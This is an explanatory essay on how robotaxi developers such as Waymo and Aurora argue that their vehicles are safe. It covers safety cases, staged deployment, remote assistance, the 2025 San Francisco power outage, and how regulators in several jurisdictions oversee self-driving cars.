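A hypothetical robotaxi company wants to operate in one town, in dry weather, at up to 50 km/h. Its top claim is that its taxis are acceptably safe under those conditions with nobody at the wheel. The company defines "acceptably safe" as at most ten crashes with a serious injury per 100 million miles, about half the rate in Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. It then divides the top claim into four subclaims.

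| Sub-claim | Evidence | Serious crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Every hazard on the list has a countermeasure that works | Hazard analysis, scenario tests | 3 |
| The car reaches a minimal risk condition when a part fails | Tests with parts switched off | 1 |
| The car stops taking trips when it rains | Sensor tests, weather records | 1 |
| Hazards missing from the list are rare enough | Road tests | 4 |

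The total is nine, so the top claim holds. The figure of four in the last row takes two steps:

1. The test cars drove 20 million miles and met eight kinds of unsafe surprise exactly once. After the fixes, the formula predicts 40 more surprises per 100 million miles.
2. The company's experts judge that one surprise in ten would seriously injure somebody, which gives four serious crashes.

An engineer can support the sub-claim about listed hazards by writing a rule against each one and testing it. The step from "every known hazard has a rule" to "the residual risk is low enough" depends on the sub-claim about missing hazards, which more rules for listed hazards don't support, however good they are.

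It is also the weakest part of the case. If one surprise in five would seriously injure somebody, the total rises to 13 and the claim fails. The company could also be misled by a lucky test. A car that meets 12 such kinds in an average test would meet eight or fewer in about 15% of tests, and a count of 12 would bring the total to 11.

*Risk Management Core*, a 2023 paper on how developers should document risk, calls for a safety case with both a primary argument, which connects the evidence to the claim, and a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust that connection. In its confidence argument, the robotaxi company would have to justify the experts' figure of one in ten.

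### How Waymo makes the step

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo constructs its safety case. The top claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk. Below it are hazards from the car's architecture (such as a blind spot), its behaviour (such as driving too close to others) and the running of the service (such as unsecured cargo).

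The paper openly assumes that engineers can identify "a sufficiently exhaustive list of hazards". McCarthy's open-ended conditions and Koopman's heavy tail are both reasons to doubt this. Waymo keeps searching for unknown hazards after making its first list, a process it calls discovery, and it monitors the cars after release. But Favarò and her co-authors accept that showing the car has met a criterion "can be a matter of expert judgment", sometimes because data are limited and sometimes because real driving depends on "an infinite number of factors".

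Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, had warned that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, so Waymo's template has a column for the limits of each argument and another for rejected alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. People who didn't develop the test methods write the case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. The paper acknowledges that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS" (automated driving system). It describes the method without publishing the case itself, so outsiders can't see what was written in those columns.

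The criteria for approving a release appeared two years later. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve. Six concern how the car drives:

- Predicted collisions: crash rates at each level of severity, estimated from past driving and simulated near misses, against a human benchmark.
- Collision avoidance: simulated conflicts that other road users start. One benchmark is a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger.
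- Rules of the road: how often the car breaks the rules Waymo has prioritised, per mile or per encounter.
- Vulnerable road users: how the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists.
- Impeded progress: how often and for how long the car stops or slows where it shouldn't.
- High severity: how the car does in foreseeable situations that could badly injure someone, and how often engineers still discover new ones.

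The other six cover system hazards, cybersecurity, tests of written requirements, bugs, the tracking of open risks, and monitoring in service.

The high-severity criterion is closest to the last row of the small safety case, because a falling rate of discovery suggests that fewer dangers remain unknown. But Waymo treats this as a qualitative judgement, and the paper does not specify how low the rate must be for the search to be sufficient.

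Waymo also doesn't add the risks up, although UL 4600 recommends it. Favarò and colleagues say that a fully numerical total across such different sources of harm is "not currently achievable". Instead, the people responsible for each method write a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. No criterion automatically outranks the rest, though a single event has sometimes been enough to block a release. It's hard to see how anyone could put a cyberattack and a badly chosen stop on one scale with much precision, but without a total, the final decision is a judgement that outsiders can't recalculate.

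They can't check most of the inputs either, because the paper leaves out the numerical targets. Waymo says it left them out because industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. For the school buses, the relevant target would be the share of stopped buses that a car may pass illegally before Waymo holds back a release. If Waymo had such a target in August 2025, either the tests failed to predict that the new software would miss it, or the target was too loose.

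In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety-case programme. The auditors read the company's policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed an industry guide and an international standard. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo does what its papers describe, but it examined how the company manages its safety argument, not whether the argument is right. The auditors also found that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry best practice. Two months later, a remote assistance agent wrongly told a Waymo that a loading school bus had no active signals. One error doesn't discredit the audit, but it shows that a sound process guarantees little about a particular case.

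### How Aurora makes the step

Aurora's top claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". It divides this into claims about normal driving, faults, continuous improvement, misuse and unavoidable events, and the company itself. In its slides, Aurora (2024) counts 460 claims. More than half of them, 239, concern normal driving, when no part has failed, while 45 concern faults.

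Aurora's design includes written rules, which the company calls "invariants", such as stopping at red lights. Within the limits of these rules, the system learns from expert drivers.

Its evidence about rare events comes largely from simulation. Engineers replay common events from the road and create variations on rarer ones. For situations the lorries have never encountered, they work from NHTSA's catalogue of police-recorded crash types. They also use test tracks to collect data on people lying in the road, because this happens too rarely on highways to provide enough examples.

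The catalogue is a sensible place to look for dangers, but it covers only crashes that human drivers have had, as does Waymo's simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler. Aurora ran a similar simulation of past fatal crashes between Dallas and Houston, and says its system would have prevented all 29 crashes in which the system could have been driving the vehicle that started the conflict.

A claim closes when the car passes the relevant test. If the car fails, engineers can remove or reduce the risk, or a Safety Review Board of senior leaders can accept it. A "closed" safety case may therefore contain risks that the company knows about and has accepted. Aurora says that some risk will always remain.

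At the end of October 2024, Aurora put its readiness measure at 97%. The figure shows how much of the safety case was finished, not the probability that the lorry is safe, since the unfinished work may include the hardest claims. Aurora (2025) reports that the company closed the case before it began driverless freight runs in May 2025.

### Safer than a human on average

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that self-driving cars must cause fewer deaths on average than human drivers to be acceptably safe, but that even proof of this wouldn't be enough.

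An average can hide a shift of risk from some people to others. In one hypothetical case, total road deaths halve while pedestrian deaths double. If 100 people died before, including 20 pedestrians, 50 now die, including 40 pedestrians. The people who benefit are nearly all inside vehicles.

The average can also improve because of the car rather than the software, which Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance in ordinary cars and 80 in new cars with automatic emergency braking. A computer driving the same new cars has 90. The company can truthfully advertise a 10% improvement over human drivers in ordinary cars, although the new cars crash more often with its software than with human drivers. For Waymo, the insurance comparison with newer human-driven cars suggests that this effect is small. A company that publishes no such comparison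 can't rule out the effect.

A good average safety record can hide how the remaining crashes happen. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90% but causes all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs. A human driver who did that would be negligent, meaning less careful than an ordinary prudent person, and a good record elsewhere would be no defence. Tesla once recalled driving software that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. In another of Koopman and Widen's examples, total deaths halve but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They published this example in 2024, the year before Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses. Nobody was hurt in those incidents, but Waymo publicly defended itself with the kind of average they warn about.

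In its published work, Waymo agrees with much of this. Favarò and colleagues call the choice between averages and single events a "false choice" and say a developer needs both. Their criteria on traffic rules and vulnerable road users are meant to catch problems that an average would miss. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the targets for those criteria are strict enough, and Waymo hasn't published those targets.

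A more fundamental reply is that waiting costs lives. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report by Kalra and a colleague, Groves, as the source of the popular view that cars should go on the road once they are 10% safer than human drivers. In the example with 100 deaths, banning the cars would protect 20 pedestrians at the price of 70 people in vehicles. Anyone who rejects the cars has to explain why that is better. (The public may want far more than 10%. Koopman and Widen also cite research from 2018 in which people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only at a hundred times.)

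The reply is strong when nobody can separate the harm from the benefit. It's much weaker for violations at stop signs and school buses, where a company can correct the behaviour and keep the lower death rate. Limits on particular behaviour are also easier to test than a death rate. By the mileage formula, if a car encountered 3,000 stopped school buses and never passed one illegally, that would show with 95% confidence that it illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000, provided the encounters were varied enough to count as independent.

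### Hazards that don't look like crashes

Koopman and Widen also object to the list of hazards itself. ISO 21448 allows for new hazards after release, but it still depends on developers finding enough hazards beforehand to make the first release acceptably safe. They may not be able to if the hazards have a heavy tail, meaning that many rare hazards together account for much of the risk.

Developers can also easily leave harms out of a hazard analysis when they don't involve a collision. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. A car may stop to avoid a crash when its software can't determine what to do, and the analysis can record that stop as a success even if the car blocks a fire engine.

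Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which is a low enough overall risk. For example, a car might have to clear the lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if the car calculates no risk of a collision. Waymo's criterion on impeded progress partly overlaps with such a constraint, since it includes delays to other vehicles.

These constraints are also written rules, so a list of them can have gaps. People proposed the one against blocking fire engines, for example, only after seeing robotaxis do it. Koopman and Widen accept that designers can't foresee every constraint, and they include feedback from cars in service in their definition of safety engineering. A developer that follows their advice will keep adding to its safety case for as long as its cars are on the road.

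## Staged deployment, remote assistance and regulators' powers

Staged deployment keeps the number of cars on the road small while a developer encounters dangers it didn't find before release. The developer releases its cars in steps and expands their exposure only after gathering evidence from the previous step. Waymo has now followed much the same steps in more than a dozen cities.

### From a closed course to anyone with the app

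The first step takes place away from the public at Castle, a 113-acre closed course where Waymo evaluates new software before releasing it to its fleet (Waymo, 2020). The other steps take place on public roads. In July 2026, Waymo announced supervised driving in a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, and driverless trips for employees in four new cities (Waymo, 2026). Three of those cities had their first public riders by September, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). Dallas had started earlier, and Waymo opened the service there to everyone in August (Waymo, 2026).

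| Step | Who is in the car | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed course | Nobody from the public | Castle |
| Supervised driving | A trained specialist at the wheel | Hyundai IONIQ 5 |
| Driverless, staff only | Employees | Las Vegas |
| Driverless, limited public | A growing number of people who signed up | Denver, San Diego, Tampa |
| Driverless, open to all | Anyone with the app | Dallas |

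Before the specialist leaves the car, Waymo compares its driving in the new city with a "proven baseline", looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software if necessary (Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025)). Waymo evaluated the hardware, the software and the operations separately in San Francisco (Waymo, 2022). The release then goes through the twelve-criterion review that Favarò and colleagues describe.

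That review also determines how the release happens. Favarò and colleagues list four controls: which conditions to include in the ODD, such as denser fog; how gradually the software spreads through the fleet; how many miles the fleet may drive; and how to divide those miles among cities. A city with less familiar weather might get fewer miles.

A step back can mean suspending part or all of the service. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has sometimes been enough to restrict an active deployment. Waymo publishes no thresholds for expanding or scaling back a deployment, so outsiders can see that it made a change but can't tell whether the evidence justified it.

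### What a small start can reveal

Installing a new release on a small share of the fleet first limits the harm if the release has a fault. Suppose the fault seriously injures someone once per million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would injure about four people in the first week if every car had the release. If only 5% of the cars had it, the expected number would be 0.2.

But the fault is also harder to find, because limiting exposure reduces the evidence by the same factor. With 0.2 injuries expected in the first week, there is an 82% chance that none occur and the release looks fine. Developers can partly make up for this by watching for milder events. If the fault causes 50 near misses for every injury, there should be about ten near misses in the first week.

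A gradual release is only useful if information about failures comes back faster than the release spreads. In 2025, Waymo's school-bus software release took nearly four weeks to reach most of the fleet. At the rate of citations Waymo later knew of, the cars probably received two or three during that rollout. Yet the first event in Waymo's account came on 22 September, when most cars already had the software.

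Waymo's freeway service shows that problems can remain after every step of a staged deployment. Waymo had years of experience on freeways with a specialist present when it announced driverless freeway trips for employees in Phoenix (Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024)). It opened freeway trips to public riders in three regions almost two years later (Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025)). The first known failures at closed ramps came five months after that. Either the earlier steps included too few roadworks, or Waymo didn't learn enough from the ones they included.

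Some failures appear only in large fleets. A hundred stalled cars can close a district, where one would just be a nuisance. Shared software makes this worse because a single fault can affect many cars, which Koopman calls common-cause failure. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman points out that even if 98% of vehicles handle a dead traffic light correctly, 20 cars in a fleet of 1,000 will not.

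### People who never agreed to take part

Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but a cyclist beside it or a child getting off a school bus has not chosen to be near it. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* quotes Amy Witherite, who founded a law firm, complaining that the public should not be "used as its testing ground".

Nobody asks pedestrians to consent to learner drivers either, and pedestrians benefit if robotaxis hit fewer of them, as Waymo's record suggests they do. The complaint about consent is stronger early in deployment, when nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are safer, and when a company refuses a specific limit that a community requests, as Waymo did when Austin's schools asked it to stay away while children were travelling.

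A permit from a public authority is the closest thing to consent on behalf of other road users. How well it substitutes for their consent depends on who issues it. In San Francisco, for example, the state grants the permits, even though the city is where the cars affect people.

### Asking a person elsewhere

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives an example of remote assistance in which a car comes to oddly placed cones and sends an agent a question about which lane they close. The agent sees live video from the outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and can rewind the video. The agent may answer the question, mark a lane as closed, propose a path, or ask the car to use a particular lane.

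The car keeps driving itself during remote assistance and can reject a proposal. Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Many requests for help never need an answer, because the scene changes and the car resolves the situation itself.

The agents don't watch the cars between questions. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

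Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Aurora (2026) says its staff can only advise, and a lorry that gets no reply should pull off the freeway by itself. Tesla says in its letter that remote staff can drive the car as a last resort. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, and can't exceed 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but says it has never used it outside training.

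### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman argues that remote assistance makes a robotaxi safe enough only if four things go right:

1. The car knows when to ask.
2. The helper understands the scene.
3. The helper has enough time and control to resolve the problem.
4. The helper rarely makes a mistake.

The first is the hardest to engineer because learned components can be over-confident. If a car confidently classifies a closed lane as open, the error won't trigger a request for help.

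The second may require looking back in time. Koopman gives the example of a person lying near the car, who may have tripped or been hit. A "road closed" sign may be a quarter of a mile behind the car. Waymo's rewind function helps, but rewinding takes time, and Waymo measures agents on handling time as well as correctness.

Remote helpers also respond too slowly to prevent a sudden collision. Waymo says that answers take "a matter of seconds" on average, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in five seconds. The companies agree, and say the car handles these emergencies alone.

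The dispute is mostly about the fourth condition. Every company told investigators that its car would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when the advice is a proposed path, since the car can check whether a cyclist is in the way, but much less plausible when the advice answers a question of fact. A car requests help with a traffic light because it can't tell whether the light is red, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. In Austin, an agent wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals, and the car accepted the answer.

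How often a fleet acts on a wrong answer from remote assistance depends on how often it acts on any answer and how often those answers are wrong. If a fleet driving 4 million miles a week acts on one answer per 100 miles, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong, it acts on 40 wrong answers a week. At one answer per 10,000 miles and the same error rate, it acts on fewer than one wrong answer a week. The numbers in both examples are invented because the companies don't publish the real ones.

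### The senator's report

Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for some of those numbers in February 2026, and his office published the findings in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Neither the Senate nor a committee adopted the report, though some coverage called it a Senate report.

Its most important finding is that all seven refused to say how often their cars need help. Waymo replied that the figure would reveal trade secrets and is a poor measure of how well the car drives. The second point is true if most of the cars' questions are about whether a passenger has left a mess. But Waymo could publish the number of answers that affect driving, and the share that turn out to be wrong, without describing how its software works.

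The report also criticises Waymo for being the only one of the seven with agents abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo says it trains them in local US road rules and keeps the most complex tasks in the United States. It is reasonable to ask about the licence, but the wrong answer in Austin came from an agent in Michigan.

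The finding on delays is weaker. Waymo's signals typically take 150 milliseconds one way to reach its American centres and 250 to reach those abroad. The extra 100 milliseconds is trivial compared with the seconds a person needs to read the question, and a car at 50 km/h travels only about 1.4 metres in that time. According to the report, a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous, but that figure comes from research on remote driving. The report also says that nobody has established a limit for remote advice.

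### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's cars checked some dark traffic lights with a remote agent. The company had introduced this practice during its early deployment, and says it had worked in smaller outages.

This time, requests for remote assistance backed up. According to Waymo's figures in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), 829 Waymos were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of cases, the car eventually moved on by itself. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

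A surge in questions doesn't fully explain the backlog. The fleet crossed about 7,000 dark signals that day. If it crossed them all in the roughly four hours before Waymo suspended service, it averaged 29 a minute. Even if every signal prompted a question, 15 agents could have kept up by answering each one in 30 seconds. If each answer took two minutes, Waymo would have needed 58 agents, most of the worldwide staff it reported two months later. So the questions probably came in bursts, or answers took much longer than usual. The outage also hit mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and the cars need those networks to reach an agent.

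A fleet a tenth of the size would have needed only six agents, even with the slow answers. Nobody could have found the problem at an earlier step without deliberately testing for it.

The stalled cars got in the way of emergency crews. One held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire, although a first crew had already arrived. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The city accepts that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

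Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m., but reports to the city peaked between six and eight. Suspending service stops new trips but doesn't clear the cars already in the road, so Waymo also needed a plan for those cars. It has since given its cars more information about outages, trained more hotline staff and introduced a way to prioritize urgent problems. At a hearing in March, it declined to say when it would have enough capacity to guarantee faster responses.

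Zoox's letter describes another safeguard. The company monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if the staff can't keep up. That would work for a gradual rise in questions but less well when every traffic light fails at once.

Koopman wants full-scale drills, like the emergency exercise that US airports must hold every three years. He also thinks regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)). San Francisco similarly asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, exercises to test them, and data on where and for how long cars stop. Waymo files detailed stoppage data with the state but claims it is confidential, so the city can't use it to plan.

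### California's permits

California comes closest to writing staged deployment into law. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public deployment. A company also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. If it plans a change that would materially affect its passenger safety plan, it has to submit an updated plan, as Waymo did when it expanded its service.

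The DMV can also return a company to an earlier stage of testing. Its November 2026 freeway ban applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can therefore still test on freeways with a specialist in the car. To resume driverless freeway trips, it must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The rest of its California service continues, so the ban is narrower than revoking a permit.

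Since July 2026, a newer state law, AB 1777, has required companies to staff an emergency line and to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official's emergency message. During the power cut, the city sent such messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. about the fire, where a Waymo was still in the way at 5:43. The law would have made that delay a violation, but it doesn't by itself enable a stalled car to move.

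### Other regulators

The US federal government doesn't approve driving software before release. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. NHTSA gains more control when a company needs an exemption. Zoox says its exemption expressly permits remote assistance and sets training and reporting requirements for it. Markey has urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance more widely and promised a bill to regulate it.

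The federal reporting order covers crashes, so a company doesn't have to file a report under it when its cars pass school buses or block streets. NHTSA learned about the school buses from the media. European rules cover a broader range of incidents.

| Jurisdiction | Before release | After release | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Permits for each stage | Reports, emergency duties, permit limits | In force |
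| US federal | Self-certification | Crash reports, recalls | In force |
| European Union | Official approval after audits and tests | Reports on crashes and other safety events | In force since 2022, mainly for small series |
| United Nations | Audit, safety case and tests | Monitoring and reports | Text agreed in January 2026, not yet in force |
| Britain | Authorisation and, for driverless services, an operator's licence | Information duties, inspections, fines, suspension | Full system planned for late 2027 |
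| China | National pilots and local permits | Data recording and incident reports | Pilots and local services |

EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires an authority to audit how the manufacturer manages safety and to test the vehicle. After approval, the manufacturer must also report events such as driving outside the ODD or failing to reach a minimal risk condition. The regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours, roughly a third of the US average rate. By the mileage formula, showing this on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, and Waymo's 271 million miles amount to only about 9 million hours at 30 mph. Approval therefore has to rest largely on the audit, simulation and the manufacturer's argument. The original rules limited approvals to small series of up to 1,500 cars of a type per year, and in 2025 the European Commission said it would loosen them.

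The UN regulation would extend a similar approach to the many countries that have agreed to recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It would require a safety case, tests and monitoring after release. A working group sent the text forward for a vote in June 2026. Countries would have six months after adoption to object, so it couldn't take effect before about the start of 2027. The US and China aren't part of that agreement, but the UN has prepared a parallel text for countries under a different treaty.

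Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds self-driving cars to the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which is higher than that of the average driver. It makes a company legally responsible for how the car drives and makes it a crime to withhold important safety information from the regulator. That would cover a report like Cruise's, which omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. The government planned to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026, before the full system is in place.

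China relies on pilots in which ministries approve particular vehicles for particular areas, while cities issue permits for robotaxis. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 cars, each for specified roads. Transport ministry guidance from 2023 lets driverless taxis use remote safety staff, but requires at least one for every three cars. At that ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 people instead of 70 if all 3,000 of its cars were on the road, although the Chinese staff supervise the cars while Waymo's respond to requests for help. This ratio would make a surge much easier to handle, but would remove much of the saving from not employing drivers.

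US oversight of AI that reads medical scans also combines tests before sale with monitoring afterwards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most of this software after finding it about as safe and effective as a product already on the market, often based on tests with stored scans. Manufacturers must then report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. They can also agree with the FDA in advance on which changes they may make and how they will test them, so that an update within the plan doesn't need a new application. Robotaxi regulators could borrow that idea, since frequent releases are one of their main problems. Monitoring is harder in medicine, though, because errors can take longer to discover. A doctor may catch the software's mistake before it does harm, but a tumour that both miss may not be discovered for years, whereas a robotaxi records its own collisions.
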